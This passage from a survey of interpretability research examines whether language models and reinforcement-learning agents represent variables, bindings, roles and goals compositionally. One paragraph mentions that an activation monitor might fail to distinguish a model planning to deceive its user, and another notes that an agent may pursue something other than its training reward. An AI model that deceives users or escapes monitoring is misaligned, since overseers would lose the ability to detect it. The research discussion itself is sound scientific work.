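
The score of 99.9 percent therefore comes from at least two mechanisms, and we can't tell from it how much each contributes. A network can have a rule and also use a shortcut, just as people who can do long multiplication still remember that 12 times 12 is 144. But the test programs came from the same generator as the training programs, and on those the shortcut and the rule agree whenever the answer is on line 1.

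The trace is also incomplete. In four-step programs, the signal disappears after the second link of the chain, although the network still answers correctly. The path in the table therefore explains shorter chains better than the longest ones in the training data. Perhaps the number is in several vectors after the second link, so replacing one of them makes no difference.

### Longer programs and longer chains

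Wu and colleagues ran three further tests that the training data don't directly prepare the network for. In one, they trained a new network without 10 percent of the possible pairings of variables with numbers. It did as well as the original, so it can't have relied on a memorized list of pairings. But this result shows only weak systematicity on Hadley's scale, because every letter and digit had already appeared in the relevant position in other pairings.

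The second test varied program length from 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later. When it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. This difference in behaviour is good evidence for two mechanisms, because only the shortcut is tied to the training length, not the chain-following method. Oddly, the network fails at some of the easiest programs because it has a special method for them.

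The third test used chains of up to 13 steps, more than three times the longest in training. Accuracy again stayed high, except when the answer was on line 1 or 2. This suggests productivity, but not decisively. If these programs had 16 assignments, as in training, a 13-step chain would leave only three lines for distractors. A network could then do well by choosing the number on which most of the program depends, without following the queried variable. A better test would lengthen the distractors along with the chain.

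The result is also hard to reconcile with the trace. If the number moves about one link per layer between layers 6 and 10, the network should run out of layers long before the thirteenth step.

Work on larger models suggests how a network could get around this. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) gave similar chains to thirteen pretrained language models, which had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The models reliably followed chains of only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. The researchers then added a small trainable transformation at one layer of Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, and left the original weights unchanged. Accuracy on 24-line chains rose from 15.5 to 99 percent.

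The added transformation changes each token's vector separately, so information still moves between lines only through the model's original heads. Jin and colleagues used probes to test how far down a chain a line's vector revealed which chain the line belonged to. In 16-line programs, this information reached line 5 after layer 16 and line 16 after layer 22. One layer can cover several links because the model processes the lines in parallel. Once each line's vector contains names from further up its chain, heads can reach back several links at a time, and by layer 22 they reached back seven. Something similar might explain how Wu and colleagues' network follows 13-step chains, but they measured only accuracy on those chains.

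These results also show that a model can have a mechanism without using it. By default, Qwen3-8B appears unable to follow references beyond three or four lines, but its heads can do much more when their input changes slightly.

### Variables in new positions

None of these tests puts a variable in a new position, as strong systematicity requires. Wu and colleagues could have trained their network on programs where the letter k appears only on the left of an equals sign, as in "k = 3", and then tested it on programs that contain "m = k". Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) ran a closely related test on a smaller network in *Assign and Add*.

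Their transformer has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a single feed-forward network. It adds two numbers modulo 59, so results start again from 0 after 58. Either number can be a variable, as in "c = 1, b = 17, b + 19". During training, Exoo and colleagues kept a few of the twelve variables out of one of the two places in the sum. They also excluded about 30 percent of the possible pairs of numbers, whether or not the sum used variables. If 1 + 3 was excluded, so was "c + 3" whenever c was 1. The network scored 99.6 percent on variables in new places and 99.4 percent on the excluded pairs.

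Analysis of the weights shows that the transformer actually looks up the variables' values. In the first layer, each assigned number picks up the name of the variable before it, and the last token of the sum picks up the names of the variables to be added. In the second layer, that last token attends to the numbers with matching names. The feed-forward network then receives almost the same vector whether the program contains the two numbers directly or refers to them by variables. By itself, this last stage adds 99.94 percent of all pairs correctly.

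However, a network can pass the test of new places while ignoring the order of the two numbers, because b + 14 equals 14 + b. Subtraction would be a fairer test, since order matters there, as it does in "Zoe loves John". The definition of strong systematicity in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) is also more demanding. It requires new positions inside embedded sentences, and training data that leave out a significant fraction of the possible pairings of words and positions.

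Even so, until about step 14,500 the network failed completely on two-variable sums with b in a position that training had excluded, because the last token gave b too little weight. This fault was gone by step 16,000, although the training data still contained no such sums. In a second run, the same fault affected a different variable, k. For thousands of steps, the network had a working lookup and a working adder but could not use them for one variable in one position.

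A stricter test uses variable names that never occurred in training. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues proved that transformers given a very large amount of training data can generalise to unseen symbols when they only have to classify the input. Tasks whose answer depends on the symbols themselves are harder. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained 10-layer transformers on logic problems with rules like "If A then B" and found that standard versions fail when even one name is new.

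They identify two causes. First, the network learns never to write a token it never had to write during training. Second, the vectors for unused names become nearly identical during training, so the network can't tell two new names apart. A common training method shrinks all weights slightly at each step, which also shrinks the difference between these vectors. The corrections made during training don't restore that difference, because they are almost the same for any two unused names.

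When Lazić and colleagues froze every name's vector at its random starting value, the networks did generalise to unseen names. In Niklasson and van Gelder's experiment, by contrast, a new symbol worked only because its code resembled those of familiar symbols. Random codes have no such resemblance, so a network that reasons correctly with them must use an operation that depends on where a name recurs and hardly at all on which name it is. Names treated this way are close to what classical theorists call variables.

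### Adding numbers and adding months

Programs with one-letter variables are very different from ordinary text. Addition in pretrained language models is a useful comparison because either one general rule or a large enough collection of partial rules would cover every case.

Earlier studies suggested that models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than one general algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models, including Meta's Llama3-8B. It located the units that matter most for each arithmetic operation, about 200 in each of the later layers, and found that 91 percent of them follow some simple pattern. One unit, for instance, is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. For "226 − 68 =" it slightly raises the probability of 158, along with other numbers in that range. The combined effect of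 many such units picks out the answer. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics" and concludes that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor memorise sums. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that a smaller model, Gemma-2-2b, does not learn one general rule for addition.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Earlier work had shown that the model represents the months in a circle, which suggested that it might instead move six places around that circle.

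The best evidence comes from swaps between tasks. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find the subspaces that hold the result, then copied the state from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months. The model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it answers ordinary questions about months. Copying the state from the question about August into a plain addition made the model output 14. Swaps in this direction gave the predicted number in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced the name of a month.

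Questions with the sums 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they produce different numbers after a swap. If the model had moved around a circle of twelve months, the two states should have been the same. Swaps also showed that many errors occurred after the addition, when the model converted the sum to a month. For questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap still recovered the correct sum 63 percent of the time.

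Much of the adding depends on 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the feed-forward units there. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other feed-forward units in that layer reduced it only to 86 percent. By the same criterion, 16 units matter for months and 15 for weekdays, and all of them are among the 28.

Separate groups of these units track the sum's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. If the sum is 22, dividing by 20 leaves 2, as it would for 2, 42, 62 and 82. Dividing by 50 leaves 22, which rules those four out. The smaller divisors make the answer more precise. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two units that track odd and even, probability moved to neighbouring wrong answers.

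A single unit of this kind looks much like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, since it responds to a simple pattern and raises the probability of many numbers at once. The two accounts therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A collection of simple detectors can amount to one procedure if together they cover all the sums in a regular way. Labelling units one at a time can't show whether they do, because this depends on the whole collection.

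Reuse across contents is good evidence of compositional structure because a patchwork of separate rules gives no reason to expect it. If the model had one set of rules for months and another for plain numbers, a state from "6 + 8 =" should be meaningless in a question about months, and damaging the part that adds plain numbers should not affect answers about months. Unlike swaps within a single task, such as those on the equality network, swaps between tasks test directly whether a state makes the same contribution in each, as a constituent must.

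The finding covers only one model and forward addition, so nobody knows whether the model uses the same units for "four months before July". Feucht and colleagues also do not explain how the model converts 14 into February, the step where many of its errors arise.

Reuse can also be hard to see at the level of units. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, studied seven such tasks in Qwen2.5-7B, including months, weekdays and musical notes. For each task, they searched separately for a small set of units sufficient to perform it. The sets for a typical pair of tasks shared only about 12 percent of their combined units. Yet when they silenced one task's units while the model worked on a second task, then gave those units the activity they had during the first task, performance often recovered. It recovered far more when both tasks called for the same shift, such as two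 places forward.

Two tasks can therefore have compatible states even if a search finds different units for each, so a low overlap doesn't prove that a model has separate rules. The transplanted activity may have carried the position of the answer instead of the operation that leads to it, because in these experiments a source example with the same shift also started, and therefore ended, at a similar place in its cycle. Testing source examples that reach the same position by a different shift could distinguish these possibilities.

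## Who loves what: binding of entities in language models

After "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a language model should answer "Who loves pie?" with "Ann". To do this, its vectors must show which name goes with which food. A record of which names and foods the text mentions is not enough, because the same ones occur in "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam". Psychologists call this the binding problem. The program-following transformer faced the same problem with "b = 8" and "q = b", but it trained only on such programs, while the models below learned mostly from ordinary text.

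### Tags that mark the pairs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model adds matching tags to the two members of a pair. They call these tags binding IDs. Their main test used texts about where two people live. In one, Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand. On their account, the vectors are sums:

- Alice's vector = code for Alice + name tag 1
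- France's vector = code for France + country tag 1
- Bob's vector = code for Bob + name tag 2
- Thailand's vector = code for Thailand + country tag 2

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country whose tag matches Bob's. The tags for a name and its country can be different lists of numbers, as long as later layers can match them.

In their first test, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the vectors for France in the language model LLaMA-30B with those for the first country in another text, about other people. The model then gave the new country's capital when they asked about Alice, and its answers about Bob stayed the same. So the link to Alice can't depend on a copy of her name inside the country's vectors, because the new vectors came from a text that never mentioned her.

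The second test used addition. Over 500 samples, the researchers averaged the vectors for the second country and subtracted the average for the first. The particular countries largely cancel out, which leaves the difference between the two tags. They added this difference to France's vector and subtracted it from Thailand's to swap the countries' tags, then did the same with the names. The table shows how often the model's answers still agreed with the original text.

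| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Countries and names | 97% | 99% |

If the additions had only damaged the vectors, the model would have guessed between two countries and been right about half the time. Scores near zero mean it reversed the pairs. The last row is stronger evidence, because a second exchange should undo the first, and it did. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

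Tags also transfer between tasks. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt removed the differences between the tags, which reduced accuracy to about the one third expected from guessing. Adding tags measured in other texts about capitals raised accuracy to 88 percent. Tags from sentences about favourite foods raised it to 80 percent, and tags from descriptions of coloured shapes to 71 percent. Random vectors left it at 31 percent. A tag therefore makes much the same contribution whether it joins a person to a city or a colour to a shape, as a constituent should.

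Some mixtures of two tags also worked as tags, but the model confused pairs whose tags were too similar. Smolensky's theory predicts the same kind of confusion between similar role vectors.

Language models don't always use this mechanism. When lettered options came before a multiple-choice question, a different model seemed to store each letter and its option together in one place, without a shared tag.

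### Reading out whole statements

If tags mark the pairs, a researcher should be able to read complete statements from a model's vectors. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) did this with Tulu-2-13B in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Each text gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people. Four linear probes picked out the names, countries, occupations and foods. The method then compared the vectors within 50 of the 5,120 dimensions, using a subspace, and assigned each country, occupation or food to the name it matched best. The output was a list of six statements, such as "Carol lives in Italy".

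The researchers fitted the probes to simple template sentences. On new texts of that kind, all six statements were correct 97 percent of the time. The rate fell to 55 percent for short stories with the same content and 26 percent for Spanish translations of the stories, partly because the probe for foods did poorly in Spanish. When a random subspace replaced the 50 dimensions, the method never got all six right, so the pairing depends on those dimensions.

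The probes were most useful when the model's answers were wrong. After the instruction "Always answer the opposite", direct questions recovered all six facts from 7 percent of the template texts, while the probes recovered them from 98 percent. The model evidently still represented the correct pairs but did not output them.

### Pointers and addresses

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model gets from a question to the right pair. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B, using stories in which two characters each fill a container. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. On their account, every character, container and drink gets a marker that records whether it came first or second. Qin Dai and colleagues had described such markers in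 2024 and named them ordering IDs. Retrieval then takes three steps:

1. The vector for "coffee" collects the markers for Carla and the cup, next to its own marker, "second drink".
2. The question brings the markers for Carla and the cup to the last token of the prompt. Attention matches them with the copies stored at "coffee" and fetches "second drink".
3. In later layers, attention uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee" and fetches it as the answer.

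Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. The marker at the last token is a pointer, the matching copy in the story is an address, and the information attention retrieves from there is the payload. The program-following transformer used its vectors as memory similarly, but its addresses were variable names.

The best evidence comes from a swap that produced an answer neither run gave on its own. Prakash and colleagues ran a second story in which the correct answer was the first drink, tea, and copied the last token's vector from that run into the run about Bob and Carla. When they copied it anywhere between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", the first drink in Bob and Carla's story. After layer 56, the same swap produced "tea". The earlier state therefore works much like a variable. It represents "first drink", whichever drink that is, and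 the model replaces it with a particular word only in later layers.

Ordering IDs may be compatible with another of Feng and Steinhardt's results that seems to contradict them. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the signal for each token's position, so that the two names in effect swapped places, the model's answers barely changed. An ordering ID is part of a token's vector, so it can stay the same when that signal changes. Feng and Steinhardt's tags may be the same thing as ordering IDs. In the later work on propositional probes, the binding subspace did partly capture the order of names and attributes.

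### Three ways to find a partner

In a story with two characters, each one is either first or last. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and found that, in the middle of a list, order is a poor guide to which entities belong together. They argue that models combine three mechanisms, which this text can illustrate: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"

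- **By position.** The last token carries "group 4", and the model fetches the food in the fourth group.
- **By the bound partner.** The last token carries "Tim", and the model fetches the food that belongs with Tim. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the lexical mechanism.
- **By direct pointer.** The last token carries a pointer to "tea", and the model follows it to that word in the text. They call this the reflexive mechanism.

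The direct pointer exists because these models read from left to right. It looks redundant, since it already identifies the answer, but the vector for "Tim" can't include anything about tea, which comes later in the text. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea". Instead, the vector for "tea", which can include information about Tim, stores a pointer to "Tim". The model copies this pointer to "tea" in the question and then to the last token, where it uses the pointer to find "Tim".

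The three mechanisms give the same answer to an ordinary question, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed a swap that would distinguish between them. Their second text was "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the last token's vector from this run into the run about Tim, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. After this swap, each mechanism predicts a different food.

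| What the copied vector carries | Matching group in the original text | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position: group 2 | Joe loves jam | jam |
| Partner: Ann | Ann loves ale | ale |
| Pointer: pie | Pete loves pie | pie |
| Nothing relevant | Tim loves tea | tea |

In most interchange interventions, a failed prediction shows only that the proposed algorithm was wrong. Here, an answer of "ale" or "pie" would also show which alternative the model was using.

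The swap might have copied a finished answer instead of a pointer, because "pie" is also the correct answer in the second text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed Ann's food in the second text to cod, which the original text doesn't mention. The model did not answer "cod" after a swap at the same layer, but it did after a swap one layer later. The earlier vector must have held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in a text without cod.

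They also found that the pointer and partner mechanisms depend on different connections. When they stopped the key word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence, accuracy on questions about the first item in a group fell to 6 percent. Accuracy on questions about the second item was still 90 percent when they stopped the key word from attending to any of the listed items. This makes sense because the question supplies the partner's name, but the model has to get the pointer from the text.

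### Twenty groups

When position indicated the first or last of 20 groups, it determined Gemma-2-2B's answers almost alone. When it indicated a group in the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of them. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the indicated one, which suggests that position identified the group only approximately. The other two mechanisms were more exact. The pointer mattered most for the first item in a group and the partner for the last, as expected if the model reads from left to right.

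The study covers ten tasks and nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine models did two of the tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians and their instruments. Only Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did all ten. The pattern was similar across models and tasks, so it probably doesn't depend on one model's training or one kind of sentence.

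Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a causal model that combines the mechanisms. Suppose that after a swap, position indicates group p, the partner indicates group l, and the pointer indicates group r. The score for group i is

w × N(i; p, σ) + u(l) if i = l + v(r) if i = r.

N is a bell curve centred on p. Its width σ depends on p and is greatest when p is in the middle of the list. The weights u and v each add to the score of a single group. A standard formula then turns the 20 scores into probabilities. The researchers fitted the weights to Gemma-2-2B's answers on the music task, averaging 150 swaps for each of the 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations of p, l and r.

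On held-out combinations, the causal model agreed with Gemma to 95 percent. This figure compares two sets of probabilities and is not the share of answers the model predicted correctly. The measure is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all. A model that gives every group the same probability scores about 0.5, so the comparisons in the table are more informative than the 95 percent alone.

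| Causal model | First item asked for | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without partner | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Exact position, the standard explanation before this study, predicts no better than assigning equal probabilities. Earlier researchers had good reason to favour it because they mostly used two or three groups, and position works well for the first and last.

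Long texts weaken the exact mechanisms. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, the results changed little at first, but the partner mechanism gradually lost influence. With 10,000 tokens of filler, position was almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may explain why language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long prompts.

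### One operation or three

A classical symbol system could find Ann's food with one rule that works equally well for the second pair and the eleventh. These models have three mechanisms, and the influence of each depends on the pair's position, so it may seem wrong to say they have a single binding operation.

But the mixture differs from the patchwork network, which had a separate rule for each name, because each of the three mechanisms can apply to any name and any food. The mechanisms also normally lead to the same group, and when Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with one of the other two, the model consistently gave the answer those two shared. Together, the mechanisms find the partner of the item in the question, so at this level of description the models have one operation with several partly redundant implementations.

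This defence works less well for the difference between "What does Ann love?" and "Who loves pie?" A model relies more on the partner to answer the first question and more on the pointer to answer the second. In principle, it could learn one of these mechanisms without the other, and would then be much better at one kind of question when asked about the middle of a long list. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that abilities like these occur together because they have a common basis. Here the only mechanism that serves both questions equally is position, which is the least precise of the three.

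It would also matter if the mixture depended on the words themselves, just as accuracy in Lake and Baroni's network depended on which colour a word named. Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged over many names and foods, so their causal model would not reveal such a dependence. One could test for it by keeping the positions fixed and comparing one name with another.

### When either could be the lover

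The 1988 argument requires a model to distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", which contain the same pair in swapped roles, but none of these experiments tests this. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tasks, each role has its own set of items, such as people for who loves and foods for what is loved. A model that stored Ann and pie as an unordered pair could still answer both "Who loves pie?" and "What does Ann love?", because only Ann is a person.

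The same is true of the propositional probes, which output "lives in" only because Laos is a country. Feng and colleagues leave the binding of roles to future work. The difference between name tags and country tags could mark the type of word just as well as the role, because in those texts every name has one role and every country has the other.

A harder text for the three mechanisms would be "Bill is loved by Ann, Bill loves Joe. Whom does Bill love?" Ann and Joe are both people, come after Bill, and are his partners, so besides finding Bill's partners, the model has to identify the pair in which he is the lover. None of the ten tasks includes such a case, because no item occurs in more than one group.

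Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested reversible roles directly in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* They compared sentences like "the lawyer saved the author" with their passives ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and their reversals ("the author saved the lawyer"). In BERT, GPT-2 and two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, the original sentence's vector was closer to that of the reversal than to that of the passive, whereas people judged the passive to be more similar. Grammatical form evidently affects these vectors more than roles do, but a role could still occupy a few dimensions out of thousands.

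Denning and colleagues trained a linear classifier to decide whether two sentences had the same roles or opposite ones, using sentences like "the man gave the milk to the woman" in twelve constructions. They found little evidence of roles in the models' vectors, but their classifier could easily miss them. Suppose one number in each sentence's vector is +1 when the man gives the milk and −1 when the woman does. The classifier received the difference between the two sentences' vectors, where this number becomes 0 if the roles match and either +2 or −2 if they don't. No single threshold separates 0 from both +2 and −2, so the classifier would do badly even though the vectors encode the roles. Joining the two vectors end to end, which they also tried, doesn't solve the problem. They did find that some of BERT's attention heads distinguish roles across different constructions.

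Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, probed for the role itself in three models with 12 to 27 billion weights. In the test sentences, the same noun could be agent or patient and could come first or second. By contrast, these linear probes read the role almost perfectly from the full activation vectors, even for pairs of nouns that weren't in the probes' training data. The models must therefore encode the same role similarly for different nouns.

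It is less clear that the models use this code. Dawlah and colleagues pushed the vectors along a direction they had fitted to roles. A push that makes "the doctor" a more likely answer in every sentence changes the model's answers but not how it assigns roles. A push that changed the assignment should reduce the difference between sentences in which the doctor is the agent and those in which the doctor is the patient. By this measure, their push had no more effect than control pushes of the same strength. The direction may have been the wrong one to push along, as the probe's directions often were in the taxi model.

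Their main concern was a monitoring method that translates a small part of an AI model's activity into words. They could not reliably read roles from that part, so a monitor that relied on it might fail to distinguish a model that plans to deceive its user from a user who plans to deceive the model.

Some evidence suggests that models use codes for reversible roles in spatial questions. If someone asks where the cup is relative to the plate, exchanging the two objects reverses the answer. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) describes pushing the vectors for the two objects in opposite ways along a role direction. This changed the model's preference between the correct and reversed answers more than a control push did, whichever object the question mentioned first. A change in preference is weaker evidence than a swap that reliably produces the reversed answer.

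McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, present the most direct evidence of reusable roles. They fitted tensor products to seven language models, extending a method they had used on small recurrent networks. When they replaced a model's own vectors with the fitted ones, its behaviour changed little. They also edited the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", removing "clever" as an adjective of the subject and adding it as an adjective of the object. The model then behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Either noun could be clever, so word type can't explain this result, though it could explain the one with people and foods.

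A good fit alone doesn't rule out a separate code for every combination of word and role. To test this possibility, McCoy and colleagues fitted their tensor products to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject. The fitted equation still worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject, which would be impossible if the code for that combination had nothing in common with the codes for "scientist" in other roles and for other subjects. This is evidence of representational systematicity, because the code for a familiar combination is predictable from parts that also occur elsewhere. It doesn't test whether the language model can handle a word in a new position, since the model had presumably seen scientists as subjects many times in training.

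## Goals as parts: maze and Sokoban agents

People can believe that the doctor helped the lawyer, hope that she did, or intend to make her do it. Philosophers call belief, hope and intention propositional attitudes, and they call what all three share, here the doctor helping the lawyer, their content. A goal can likewise be divided into a content, such as reaching the cheese, and an attitude, wanting it.

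In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should explain AI systems in terms of such attitudes, which he calls propositional interpretability. Ideally, this would produce a running log of a system's attitudes. A chess program's log might list the goal of winning and, separately, the judgement that a certain queen move would probably win. Producing such a log takes more than finding which concepts are active inside a system, because a system that believes a war has started and a system that aims to start one both represent a war.

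### Telling a goal from a belief

Chalmers's simplest example is a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, so it keeps the heating on. We could switch the heating off by fixing the reading at 80, which changes something like a belief, or by lowering the setting to 50, which changes something like a goal. The two edits have the same immediate effect but different later ones. If the room cools to 40 degrees, the thermostat with the new setting turns the heating on, while the one with the fixed reading leaves it off. If the reading also drives a display, only fixing the reading changes the display.

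A goal that is a separate part of an agent should therefore pass three tests. We should be able to change the goal without changing the agent's beliefs. The same goal should lead to suitable actions when the agent's beliefs and surroundings are new. And changing the goal should redirect the agent's whole course of action, as wanting something else would. These tests build on the principle that an agent acts in ways that would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true, which Chalmers thinks is part of what belief and desire mean.

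An agent that reaches some cheese may have no part that represents a goal. It may instead store the cheese's location and have fixed machinery that heads for whatever location is stored. Or it may have a plan (a series of future moves) or a reflex, such as turning right at every junction. Blocking the agent's path can reveal that it has only a plan or reflex, because neither provides a way around the obstacle. But this test can't distinguish a goal from a stored location, since the fixed machinery may find another route to the same place.

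### Whether to ascribe goals at all

Some philosophers object that AI systems can't have goals because they lack minds, consciousness or understanding. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using a broader notion of attitude that doesn't require a mind and applies even to thermostats. Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that belief and desire are crude categories of folk psychology. Chalmers accepts that better categories may replace them, but expects the new ones to include something like goals and models of the world.

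Another objection is that we can already predict everything the system does from its algorithm. Chalmers replies that such a prediction may be too complicated for people to follow, doesn't explain why the system acted, and misses generalisations. This seems right, since two programs with very different code can both be trying to win at chess.

These replies make it reasonable to speak of goals, but they don't show that a goal is a part of the agent. Millière and Buckner describe an interpretationist view on which a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them is the most tractable way to explain its behaviour. On that view, a giant table of moves could have goals. Chalmers also holds that a network can have attitudes without having a language of thought or being built around beliefs and desires. So we can correctly say that an agent wants the cheese without knowing whether it has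 compositional structure.

Goals are also harder to probe for than beliefs, because researchers can label the discs on an Othello board but have no independent record of an agent's goals. They could use the training reward as the label, but the agent may have learned to pursue something else.

Chalmers distinguishes currently active attitudes, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing ones, which it would encode in its weights. An agent that has had the same goal throughout training might encode that goal only in its weights, in which case swapping activations would never reveal it.

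### Cheese in the corner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained networks to move through mazes using reinforcement learning, a method that makes actions more likely if they tend to lead to reward. The agent starts in the bottom left, sees a picture of the maze and gets 10 points when it reaches a piece of cheese. The network that later researchers studied most closely was trained on 100,000 mazes, with the cheese always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

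Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, then placed the cheese anywhere in the maze. They examined 5,239 mazes in which the agent had to choose at some point between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes. In many of the others, it went towards the corner even though the cheese was not there.

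Three distances predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was near the corner, and when it was near the point of choice, whether that distance was measured in steps or in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the context selects among them. The data would also fit one general tendency to move up and right, plus an attraction to nearby cheese.

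They take the effect of straight-line distance as a sign that seeing cheese close by activates the goal, since only the number of steps should matter to an ideal agent. This is weak evidence, because leaving out straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only to 81.7 percent, and the distance had no effect in three of the twelve similar networks they checked.

### Editing the cheese's location

The network is convolutional, so each layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Each layer produces a stack of grids, called channels, whose positions correspond to places in the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these channels were active where the cheese was. Because the weights are shared across positions, moving the cheese produces much the same pattern in a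 different position. This sharing is built into the architecture, unlike in Othello-GPT.

The researchers copied these 11 channels from one maze into another. The swap changed the agent's most likely move at the decision point in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. A rate below 100 percent is partly expected in the first case, because two cheese locations can call for the same move. The 11 percent shows that the channels also carry information other than the location of the cheese.

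A much smaller edit, setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to 5.5, also often made the agent ignore the real cheese and go to the part of the maze that the number stood for. The network combined the new destination with the existing walls, so the agent took a suitable route without anyone specifying its turns. This is good evidence that the network uses a replaceable record of a location.

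Editing these channels only partly controls where the agent goes. To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct route. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. If every move had the average probability, the agent would walk straight to a square ten steps away about 1 percent of the time with one edit and 3 percent with eleven. Success varied greatly with the target, and it was much easier to steer the agent to squares near the route to the top-right corner. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways that the researchers didn't find.

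### Does the agent want the cheese?

These edits resemble forcing the thermostat's reading. They make the network respond as if the cheese were somewhere else, but they don't change whatever makes it move toward cheese.

Another experiment came closer to finding a state of wanting cheese. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with and without cheese and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but in most of the mazes they inspected, the agent behaved just as it did when the cheese was hidden from view. The vector worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, and adding it didn't make the agent more likely to go for the cheese. A state of wanting cheese should influence the agent wherever the cheese is, and strengthening it should presumably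 have some effect. The vector is better understood as the information that there is cheese in a particular place.

Experiments in this maze can't really distinguish what the agent wants from what it believes, because the agent uses the cheese's location for only one purpose. A better test would train an agent to fetch either cheese or water, depending on a signal at the start. Researchers could then copy the state that the signal produces in one run into a run that began with the other signal. If that state is a goal, the agent should switch to the other item, wherever it is, and its records of both locations should stay the same.

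The agent's tendency to head for the corner is a different case. Nothing in the picture marks the corner as special, so the tendency is probably in the weights. The agent heads for the corner even in mazes it has never seen, so it isn't repeating a fixed series of moves. However, a preference for passages that lead up and to the right would explain much of this behavior, and the agent often stops short of the corner.

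Mini and colleagues could strengthen this pull toward the top right corner. They altered a maze so that a path led to the extreme top right, then subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding the resulting vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to. They suggest that the vector makes the corner a higher priority. It might instead make the network represent an open path there, much as the cheese vector carries information about cheese. Either way, the pull limits what the other edits can do. When the researchers copied in channel activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually still went to the top right.

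### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player must push four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that plays the game well. It runs through its three convolutional layers three times before each move. The whole network was trained by reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of how boxes move and no built-in procedure for searching through moves.

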